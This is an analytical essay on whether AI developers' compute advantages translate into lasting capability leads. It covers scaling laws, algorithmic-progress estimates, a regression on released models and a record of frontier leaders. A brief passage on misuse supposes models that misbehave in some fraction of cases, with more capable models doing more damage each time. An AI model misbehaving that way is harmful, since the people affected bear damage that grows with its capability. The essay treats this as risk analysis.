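The accuracy gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to about one. The "number of nines" measures the error's order of magnitude, so 99% accuracy is two nines and 99.9% is three. On that scale, the leader's advantage grows from 0.2 nines to 1.7. Halving the error takes about 90 times as much compute. The leader's compute grows that much in 1.7 years, and the follower's in 3.3.

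Someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day would barely notice the difference between the two models in year twenty. But a company that used them to process a million invoices would get about 12,000 mistakes from one and 240 from the other.

The derivation builds on work by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who found a similar problem in claims that large models suddenly acquire new abilities. Stanford HAI reports that Schaeffer attributed the apparent jumps to researchers' choice of metric.

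Diminishing returns also depend on whether the user wants reliability on tasks of a fixed length or the ability to complete longer tasks. The sequel describes two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be correct each time. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible at a tolerable error rate. The advantage of a more expensive model eventually disappears for the first engineer, because success can't exceed 100%. It persists for the second, because the number of steps a model can complete grows in proportion to one divided by its error rate per step.

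To illustrate this, the sequel uses measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests the length of tasks AI agents can complete. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's "time horizon" is the length at which it succeeds half the time. The illustration assumes that the leader's horizon doubles every seven months, and that a follower with GPT-4's budget started level with it in March 2023. On those assumptions, the leader's advantage on four-hour tasks peaks at about 47 percentage points around the start of 2028 and falls to eight points by 2033, when the follower's time horizon is 67 hours and the leader's is about 14,000 hours.

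These figures are stylised, and the leaders have so far improved faster than the assumed trend. The trend gives a horizon of about three hours for early 2026, when METR measured about 12 hours (719 minutes) for Claude Opus 4.6.

Games provide the third pair. A player's strength can be measured on a scale where someone with twice your strength has two-to-one odds of beating you. Researchers have found that in several board games, strength on this scale grows as a power of training compute, so the metric is mighty. The win rate against a fixed opponent is meek, because any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion and a supercomputer can't do much better against a human.

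Two programs that look equally good against people can be badly mismatched against each other. Suppose that strength grows with the square root of compute. In year ten the leader has about 338,000 times the follower's effective compute and therefore 580 times its strength. Both might beat every human almost every time, but the leader wins more than 99% of the games between them.

Chess also shows how this advantage can run out. The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the best chess engines would draw endlessly from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers have them play from unbalanced positions to find out which is better. When both engines play almost perfectly, even a very large difference in compute may not produce a win.

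### Reading a lead off a chart

The essay argues more broadly that researchers have no scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of extra capability. A higher score is decent evidence that one model is better than another, but poor evidence of how much better it is.

Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to time horizon, this one version update would have added more capability than the entire previous history of AI. The essay suggests taking the logarithm of time horizon instead, partly because the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them.

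Measuring ability by the logarithm of time horizon would make the leader's advantage look smaller, but the gap would still widen every year, because that logarithm rises in proportion to log C, which is well above the boundary. Only a scale that has an upper limit or grows extremely slowly would reverse this conclusion. The essay gives no reason to rule out such a scale, because test scores could relate to real ability in almost any way that preserves the ranking.

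Percentage gaps between scores can also suggest convergence where there is none if the scale's zero point is arbitrary. This is true of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. GPT-5 originally scored 2.7 on it and now scores 150, because Epoch AI changed the scale. DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, repeats a calculation based on this index that the best model's advantage over a model at the 90th percentile has shrunk from 26% to 6%, and infers that AI may be turning into a commodity.

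Percentages mean little on such an index. A constant lead of ten points is 10% when the follower scores 100 and less than 7% when the follower scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so any fixed lead would shrink as a percentage. (Kedrosky also reports that the best models once stood almost 50 points above the average. A narrowing in points would be better evidence, though it depends on which models the index includes.)

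### Where the argument may fail

Both papers assume that the follower receives every improvement in algorithms. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that, below the frontier, proprietary and shared techniques have been equally important for efficiency. If the follower gets only the shared half, algorithms multiply its effective compute by 1.67 each year instead of 2.8. The gap in loss then peaks at 0.34 after about four years and is still 0.21 in year ten, more than twice what it would be with full sharing. If the follower got no algorithmic gains, cheaper chips would eventually close the gap, but it would still be 0.30 in year twenty. Secrecy can therefore delay convergence for decades, but it doesn't change which metrics are meek as long as the follower's compute keeps growing.

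The leader's spending may also stop growing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* proves that meek metrics stay meek if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, though convergence takes longer. If the leader's budget stopped growing altogether after five years, the ratio of reducible losses would stay at about 2.7 instead of rising to 52. Permanent divergence on that scale therefore needs a permanent rise in relative spending. (Algorithms that help large training runs more have a similar effect to faster spending growth.)

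A more basic problem is that the loss formula describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. That task involves a limited number of abilities, and a larger model mostly picks up the rarer ones. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their result holds for models that train on data they generate themselves, for instance by attempting problems and learning from the successful attempts. Two developers who do this on different problems aren't approaching the same limit, so their choice of problems may matter more than how well their models learn from them.

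This exception covers much of the recent progress. Reasoning models, which developers train partly in this way, have advanced the frontier of Epoch's index by 14 points a year, compared with six for other models. Some of that difference may come from the tests because, according to the forum essay, many new benchmarks from 2024 onwards focused on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of these models. Even so, an argument about imitating human text applies to a smaller share of AI training than it did when Chinchilla appeared in 2022.

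The meek framework can't describe contests that reward only rank, such as the government contract in the previous section, because the result depends on what several developers can do. If luck also affects the result, the expected prize depends on the chance of winning, and the same arithmetic applies as for games.

Convergence may also come too late to matter. On every meek metric where the leader gets ahead, the gap widens for a period, and that period comes later for harder tasks. On the sequel's METR-based assumptions, the gap on tasks that take a person four minutes peaked at about ten points around the start of 2025. On tasks that take a month, it would peak at about 74 points in late 2031. A follower can therefore converge with the leader on each task in turn while always being well behind on the next. Capabilities X and Y in the original model follow this pattern, which is compatible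 with everything in the meek-models papers.

### Crossing a threshold or beating an opponent

For some dangerous tasks, most of the harm becomes possible once a model can do the task at all. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* lists reproducing a known software vulnerability, automating a phishing campaign and guiding a novice through key steps towards a weapon as examples. Someone who wants to do one of these gains little from a model far above the required level. The meek result is the relevant one here. If efficiency keeps improving, many people will eventually have a model that is good enough, however far ahead the leader is by then.

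The leader's advantage then provides a period of warning before others reach the same capability. In the $1,000 example, the leader reaches a capability after five years and the follower reaches it after about 9.7. Gundlach and colleagues call the time when a few developers are far ahead a "governance window". During it, regulators can concentrate on those developers, and trusted organisations can design safety procedures before such models are widespread. A safe organisation that invested heavily could lengthen the window. They add that the window allows a small group to accumulate power. If a restricted country's compute keeps growing, chip restrictions likewise delay a threshold capability but do not prevent it.

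Other dangers have no fixed threshold. An attacker may care about how many targets it can reach, how fast it can exploit a flaw or how well it can adapt to a defender's responses. The first two have no obvious upper limit, and the third depends on the opponent. A larger compute budget could remain valuable indefinitely for these purposes, as it does when two game-playing programs compete.

The severity of harm can grow too. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* gives the example of a model that misbehaves in some fraction of cases. That fraction is bounded, but more capable models can do more damage each time. If misbehaviour became rarer by 19% a year, like the follower's reducible loss, expected harm would still rise if the damage per incident grew by more than about 24% a year.

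One misuse can involve both kinds of metric. For example, writing a convincing phishing message is a threshold task, while getting it past a filter that someone keeps improving is a contest. The attacker's and defender's abilities may not be measurable on the same scale, since finding a vulnerability and repairing it are different skills.

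## Experiments and regressions: how much of a model's strength comes from compute

The largest investors keep their lead only if differences in compute outweigh differences in method. Researchers have tested this with training experiments and regressions. In a training experiment, a team trains its own models and changes one thing at a time, so any difference in the results comes from that change. Few teams outside the big companies can afford to do this with large models, so most extrapolate from small ones. A regression uses models that developers have already released, including some very large ones. But those models differ in many ways besides compute. A company that buys more compute probably also hires better engineers and pays for better data, and a regression can only partly separate these influences.

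### The scaling laws as experiments

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) and "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) report many training runs that varied the number of parameters and the amount of text. In both, loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but the papers differ on how to use a bigger budget. With ten times the compute, the 2020 paper recommends a model about 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much text. The 2022 paper recommends increasing both about equally, to a little over three times their original size.

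The 2022 advice was better than the 2020 advice, and the improvement grows with the compute budget. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the compute a developer saves by switching to the newer advice. (The team includes all three people who wrote the meek-models paper.) For a run of 10^19 operations, the formula gives almost no saving. At 10^21 the new recipe needs a little over half as much compute as the old one, and at 10^23 only about a seventh. So although anyone could use the published correction, it helped a small university group very little and the largest developers a lot. This assumes that developers had been following the 2020 advice, which is unclear for many models.

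### Gains that grow with the budget

An earlier statistical study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), had estimated a much larger gain, with better algorithms making training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which inventions were responsible.

The researchers began with ablations, removing one improvement from a model and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements they tested, such as better optimisers and better ways of marking the position of each word, cut the compute needed by a factor of less than two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, they would make a modern model 21.7 times as efficient as the older design it replaced, but the measured figure was 7.9. Even with published estimates for improvements the researchers couldn't test, the total gain was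 less than a factor of 100.

Most of the missing progress seems to come from one change that matters more at larger scales. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which can look back at every earlier word in a passage. The older design, called an LSTM, reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach 4.4, it needed 29 times as much. The fitted curves are

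LSTM: L = 39.7 × C^(−0.067) + 1.9

Transformer: L = 86.2 × C^(−0.093) + 1.9

The transformer's larger exponent means its advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in its compute. Most other improvements had no such effect. Removing four improvements made since 2017 from the transformer left its exponent almost unchanged, at 0.089.

When these curves are extended to 2023 compute budgets, replacing LSTMs with transformers gives a 352-fold gain. The corrected scaling law contributes a factor of 3.7 and everything else 2.6, and together the three multiply to about 3,360. The two changes whose benefit depends on compute, transformers and the corrected scaling law, account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped large developers more than small ones.

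Suppose one developer has 100 times the compute of another and both switch from LSTMs to transformers. On these curves, the switch multiplies the larger developer's effective compute by a factor about six times as large as the smaller developer's. The smaller developer's reducible loss is 1.36 times the larger one's before the switch and 1.53 times after it.

But the switch doesn't change how much compute the smaller developer needs to catch up. Both developers are on the same curve again, so the smaller one still needs 100 times as much as it has. The switch does change how to read published rates of progress. Frontier transformers appear to become about 63% more efficient every year when the baseline is an LSTM, but only because developers keep training larger ones, and the same models show no yearly improvement over an ordinary transformer. A follower that already uses transformers and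 has a constant amount of compute therefore gets none of that 63%.

Small developers may therefore be catching up more slowly than the lag formula suggested. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress produced perhaps a 20-fold gain for a run of only 10^16 operations, which is less than the gain from hardware. At that rate, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget would be about 7.2 years behind instead of 3.4. This is an extreme case because the run is so small. Still, economic models often ignore how algorithmic improvements vary with scale, and *GATE* acknowledges that its measure of effective compute leaves this out.

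Large budgets may also help developers find these improvements. An invention that helps only big models can look mediocre in a small test. Other ideas look good in small tests but fail at large scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 and described many such failures.

The main weakness of the LSTM result is how far it extrapolates. The largest models in the experiment had 29 million parameters and used around 10^17 operations, but the total of 3,360 is for models using 1.3 × 10^22 operations. If the true difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger than the measured one, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the total in every case the team tried. LSTMs might also scale better with more careful tuning, since few researchers have studied how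 to train large ones.

The Epoch AI essay suggests that better training data explains much of the remaining progress. Developers now filter text heavily and generate some of it with other models. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Data also better explains why models improved over the year before the essay without much growth in training compute. It isn't clear whether better data helps large budgets more, as the transformer did. If it helps everyone equally, the case that algorithmic progress favours the largest developers is weaker than the LSTM experiment suggests.

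### Does reinforcement learning flatten out?

None of these experiments cover reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, which developers now use to train reasoning models. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this, where a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one chip. They mostly trained a model with eight billion parameters on maths problems and tested it on 1,000 problems that they had kept back. Its success rate R followed an S-shaped curve:

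R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

The model starts at R₀ and approaches a ceiling, A. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, a run with ten times C_mid achieves 91% of the possible gain, and one with a hundred times C_mid achieves 99%. The curve flattens, so the second tenfold increase in compute adds only about 8% of the possible gain.

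The ceiling depends partly on know-how. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Other popular techniques, such as changing the order of the problems, mostly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones.

This differs from the formal model, in which a better method has the same effect as a bigger budget. A developer whose recipe has a ceiling of 0.52 can't reach 0.61 by running the same training for longer. A smaller rival with the better recipe would beat it, provided both started from the same model and trained on the same problems. But a large investor can usually change the model too, and in these experiments a larger model had a higher ceiling. The equation describes only a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, so it doesn't show that returns to a developer's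 whole budget flatten in the same way.

Many runs also end well before the plateau. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that a simpler law, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score, fits runs of ordinary length very well. The law must eventually fail, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. Its predictions were reliable for average scores and mathematics up to about twice the compute used to fit it, but less reliable for coding and planning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) used runs too short to locate the ceiling, so its analysis covers only the rising part of the curve.

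Public experiments can't show how close the companies' own reinforcement-learning runs are to a plateau, but reinforcement learning started from a small base and had plenty of room to grow. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute for it as for pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Two such increases from DeepSeek's starting point would make reinforcement learning use far more compute than pretraining, so growth at that pace soon requires much more compute in total.

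### A regression on 809 models

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson, covers language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each one, the authors collected its score on MMLU-Pro and its training compute, which they calculated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Their equation is

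ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + ε

Here y is the score, corrected for lucky guesses. The left-hand side is the log-odds of y, which can keep rising as the score approaches 100%. The period term captures progress that all developers share. The developer term captures the "secret sauce", meaning what one company does better than others in all its models. This can include private data and engineering skill as well as algorithms. The remainder, ε, is specific to the individual model.

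The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute should raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%, or from 80% to about 90%.

Dividing the other terms by β converts them into compute. Shared progress between the first and last periods, which are about a year and a half apart, had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute. Compared with a group of small developers, DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently and Microsoft 60.5 times as efficiently. Among models from the same developer, after accounting for compute and release period, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

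Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores. Differences between developers explain 14%, shared progress explains about 7%, and the remaining 47% is specific to individual models.

The figure is low partly because many of the models are adaptations of others. On the leaderboard that supplied most of the data, 770 models derive from only 211 base models. Adaptations are generally recorded with the same training data total as their base model, so compute can't explain why two versions of one base model score differently. Among the major developers alone, compute's share rises to 45%.

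The result is quite different for the best model, which is what the performance effect concerns. The score of the top model in the data can be split into the same four parts. Compute accounts for 77% of it in the first period (Meta's Llama 2 70B) and 88% in the last (OpenAI's GPT-4.5). The top model's compute grew by a factor of almost 5,000 in between, far more than any of the efficiency gains.

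Splitting a single score like this requires choosing a starting point, so the change between two models is easier to interpret. The table gives the contributions in log-odds. The right-hand column compares two small models that both score just above 15%, Google's Flan UL2 and Nvidia's later Minitron 4B.

| Source of the change | Top model: 30.2% to 84.6% | Small model: 16.6% to 18.0% |
|---|---|---|
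| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

On these figures, the extra compute alone would have raised Llama 2's score from 30% to about 89%, slightly above GPT-4.5's actual score. Shared progress and the change of developer together would have raised it to only about 54%.

The right-hand column shows the access effect, in which developers use better methods to save compute. Minitron scored slightly higher than Flan UL2 with about a fiftieth of the compute. If the comparison includes smaller developers, the reduction is almost 8,000-fold.

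### How well the regression holds up

Neither of the two top models, Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, was really at the frontier. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, months before Llama 2, and reasoning models had already overtaken GPT-4.5 by the time it appeared. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and the older o1 scores 2.28. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models because they had no data on the compute such models use while answering. When they included those models, frontier progress depended less on compute, though compute was still the largest factor.

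The near 5,000-fold growth in compute is therefore misleading as a description of the industry. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, it would have grown only about 13-fold between the releases of Llama 2 and GPT-4.5.

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute either. The regression uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 operations. A commenter on the forum post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts it at about 2 × 10^26, a twentieth as much. Neither figure is certain. With the lower one and the same β, compute would contribute 1.9 instead of 2.9. Most of the puzzling −1.3 for the individual model would also disappear, because overestimating a model's compute makes it look inefficient.

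Mertens and colleagues tested this weakness by removing every model whose compute came from that source. The top model is then DeepSeek V3, with a score of 73.2%, and compute contributes 1.5. The paper gives the total change as 2.5, which must be a mistake, since the two scores are only about 1.8 apart. Compute remains the largest contributor by a wide margin, but the precise shares aren't reliable.

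Returns to compute also seem to be lower among large models. In a separate regression on the 61 largest models from major developers, β is only 0.47. At that value, the growth in compute between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5 would contribute 1.7 of the total gain of 2.5, or about two thirds rather than all of it.

Among the larger models, shared progress was equivalent to using about 50 times as much compute, compared with less than twice as much among the smaller models. Scale-dependent algorithms would produce this pattern. However, each group is small, and the estimate for the smaller models is very imprecise. A direct test of whether β had risen over time showed no statistically significant change.

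The developer effects are least certain for the companies that matter most at the frontier. OpenAI's central estimate is about ten times the efficiency of small developers, but the margin of error runs from a fifth of their efficiency to roughly 500 times it, so the regression can't show whether OpenAI is more efficient than they are. The very high figures for Microsoft and Nvidia are more precise, but they may partly reflect distillation, because the formula counts the compute that trained the small model but not the compute that trained the larger model that taught it.

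Results for the frontier were similar on a set of hard mathematics problems, where compute accounted for 75% of the top model's score in the first period and 73% in the last. But shared progress was larger, at 11-fold, and the spread within developers rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. Methods may therefore matter more when developers target a particular skill.

No statistical adjustment fully removes confounding. Comparing models from the same developer and period removes some of it, but a company may still give its biggest model the best data and its most experienced staff. The estimated effect of compute would then include some of the effect of better data and staff. The data also end in March 2025, so they can't show whether compute still dominated once reinforcement learning had become a large part of training.

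### Three, six or sixty times a year

Estimates of how quickly algorithms improve differ by a factor of about twenty. All of them measure progress as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance, but they use different models and different definitions of performance.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* gives the lowest of the well-known estimates, about three times a year. It starts from the 2022 scaling law and treats each year as if it increased a model's size and training data by a fixed percentage. Its data are 231 models from 2012 to 2023, so it mostly measures pretraining. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares that estimate with a newer one of 3.2 times a year, which other researchers derived from the falling price of running open-weight models. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about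 four times a year, according to the forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

Ho and colleagues estimate six times a year. They first used families of Llama models that share a training recipe to measure how much capability rises with compute alone. Then they calculated how much frontier models had improved beyond what their compute would predict. The estimate depends heavily on the first step. Using the first two Llama families gives four or five times a year, while using Llama 3.1 gives 20. The full range of uncertainty is one to 50.

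Aaron Scher's forum post on catch-up progress gives the highest figures. For each of a dozen or so scores on a combined benchmark index, Scher found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and drew a line through them. On the median line, the compute needed to reach a given score falls 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the lines he trusts more gives almost 60-fold. Some lines rest on only two models, and the individual results range from about twofold to 30,000-fold. His overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 200-fold.

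These differences matter a great deal to a follower. The last column below applies the lag formula to each rate, assuming that chips improve 1.4-fold a year and budgets stay constant.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | What it covers | Lag with a hundredth of the leader's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | Models at the frontier of capability | 2.2 years |
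| Scher, median | 16× | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | 1.5 years |
| Scher, weighted average | 60× | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | 1.0 years |

Scher distinguishes catch-up progress from progress at the frontier. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed for a known capability falls, so it corresponds to the access effect. Followers can train on a stronger model's outputs, and they already know that the goal is achievable. The leader has neither advantage when it attempts something new. A catch-up rate of 16 is compatible with much slower gains for the leader, so it should not be used to predict how much better next year's best model will be.

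The higher figures include some training after pretraining, which the threefold estimate leaves out. Part of that gain is offset, since a reasoning model may need less training compute but use more inference compute. A critic in the comments on Scher's post said newer models may also score well because their developers trained them for the tests or test questions leaked into the training data. Even so, that critic predicted a roughly 13-fold fall for one capability level in the year to September 2026, much more than threefold.

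The performance level chosen as the target can also change the result, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains for image classifiers. An old design can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so progress looks modest. It might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, in which case nearly all the improvement is attributed to the new design.

Most of these studies also assume that developers at any given date have equally good methods. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption is wrong and could make an estimate far too high or too low. The true rate of growth might be as much as nine times slower than one study's estimate. A researcher who worked on some of the estimates writes in the Epoch AI essay that this is potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". His best guess is still growth of about ten times a year, with a range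 from two to 50.

The study by Ho and colleagues allows a rough check on the regression's conclusion that compute drives the frontier. On their scale, the best models improve by about 0.55 points a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better methods alone would add about 0.30 points with compute held constant, and a fivefold yearly increase in compute would add about 0.27, so the two contribute about equally. Compute's share is much smaller here than the 88% in the regression, partly because this estimate uses the industry's usual growth in compute instead of a near 5,000-fold jump.

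Even if compute explains only half of the frontier's progress, it can still determine who leads, because developers share many of the improvements in method. On the same scale, having 100 times a rival's compute gives a developer an advantage of about 0.77 points. To make up for that, the rival would need methods about two and a half years ahead of the leader's.

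## The record: who has held the frontier, and with how much compute

If compute matters this much, the strongest released models should come from the developers that spend the most on it. Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines more than 50 benchmarks. All three are among the five developers that probably have the most compute, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). The other two, Meta and xAI, have never held first place. The largest training runs with public estimates produced models that weren't the best even at release.

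### Who has held first place

The table below uses scores and release dates that Epoch AI published in July 2026. Epoch AI revises old scores as it adds benchmarks, so the table shows who was ahead in hindsight, which may differ from who seemed ahead at the time.

| Period | Developer | Leading models | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 – February 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 352 |
| February – April 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 40 |
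| April – June 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 72 |
| June – September 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 |
| September 2024 – March 2025 | OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 194 |
| March – April 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 |
| April – November 2025 | OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 216 |
| November – December 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| December 2025 – June 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | about 200 |

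Epoch AI counts 17 new leaders since GPT-4. Their median time in first place is about seven weeks, and none has stayed there for 100 days. The table omits one of them, apparently Claude Opus 4.6, which beat the old record on 5 February 2026 but scored 0.3 points lower than GPT-5.3 Codex, released the same day.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but in nearly half of those cases OpenAI was replacing its own model. The lead passed from one company to another only eight times, or ten counting that day in February. By this measure, OpenAI held the lead for about 86% of the period.

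But its margins have usually been small. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points, against 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI's scores from a few weeks later put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, 161.3 to 161.0. The margin of error on each score runs from about 158 to 170, so the scores don't establish which model is better. Epoch AI acknowledges that several leads since GPT-4 would last longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

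The evidence is therefore much stronger for the three companies as a group than for any one of them. The best model has always come from one of the three, and another of them has usually been within a few points of it. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, a three-point gap is roughly eleven weeks of progress.

The pattern continued after June. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra a score of 167. But on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026), Astra only tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, though it cost about 40% as much per task. By the end of that month, Claude Opus 5.5 led both on that index.

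### What the largest training runs bought

Few developers publish their training compute, so most figures for closed models are outside estimates. The table compares Epoch AI's estimates with the same capability scores. Epoch AI labels its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score | Position at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 125.8 | First |
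| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129.0 | 1 point behind |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139.1 | 4 points behind |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 137.6 | 5 points behind |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | April 2025 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 133.0 | 12 points behind |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.1 | Less than 3 points behind |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | First |

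None of the three largest runs in the table (Grok 4, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3) produced a top-ranked model. GPT-5 took first place a month after Grok 4's release, with about an eighth of Grok 4's compute.

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the compute used in the largest training runs was growing fivefold a year. Yet in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

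*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* also uses a compute figure for GPT-4.5 about ten times Epoch AI's, which is another reason to think the regression overstated compute's contribution to the model's score.

The comparison can't be made for 2026. Epoch AI's July data include training-compute estimates for some of that year's open-weight models but none of its closed ones. So there is no public estimate for any model that has held first place since GPT-5, and nobody outside the companies can check whether the biggest training runs have started producing the best models again.

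### Why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is the clearest exception to the pattern that the largest training run produces the most capable model, and it comes from the company that has led most often. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue that trend, or 15 times the estimate in the table.

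Epoch AI's explanation starts with post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers make a model more useful, for example through reinforcement learning. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made post-training much more productive. Tripling post-training compute could help as much as tripling pretraining compute, while requiring a tiny fraction of the additional compute.

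In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, a model like GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance for about a ninth of the total cost. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

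That explains how a smaller run could win, but OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Reinforcement learning on a larger model takes longer and costs more, because the model has to attempt every problem many times. It also requires much experimentation and suitable problems, which people have to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model and saw this as a disaster.

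Large models are also expensive to run. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, 15 and 10 times GPT-4o's prices, according to Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. Epoch AI is unsure how much this expense influenced the decision, since OpenAI could have distilled a big model into a cheaper one.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total spending on research compute, including experiments as well as final training runs, still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. These figures are uncertain because they rest on press reports of OpenAI's projections. If they are roughly right, OpenAI spent far more on finding out how to train GPT-5 than on the final run.

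GPT-5 also depended on a one-time opportunity, because post-training compute can't stay far below pretraining compute for long. If it begins at 1% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months, which is one Epoch AI estimate, the two are equal after eight months. Epoch AI therefore predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but the prediction remains untested because there is no compute estimate for the model.

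A developer with a newly discovered method can thus outperform one with a much larger budget for a while. Here, the company that first exploited the method already had one of the largest budgets, so the leading group stayed the same.

### The big spenders that haven't led

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX has since acquired, is a harder case for the claim. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked its Colossus 2 as the largest operational AI data centre in the world, at about 946 megawatts. The two models tied for first place on the Artificial Analysis index that month came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

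More compute does seem to have brought xAI closer to the frontier. The December 2024 version of Grok-2, which took about 3 × 10^25 operations to train, was about six points behind the leader on Epoch's index. Grok 4 used almost 17 times as much compute and was less than three points behind. Grok 4.20 came within two points in February 2026. But xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta, two months later, was nine points behind, or about eight months at the frontier's usual pace. (It was a beta version and may not represent the best that xAI could do.)

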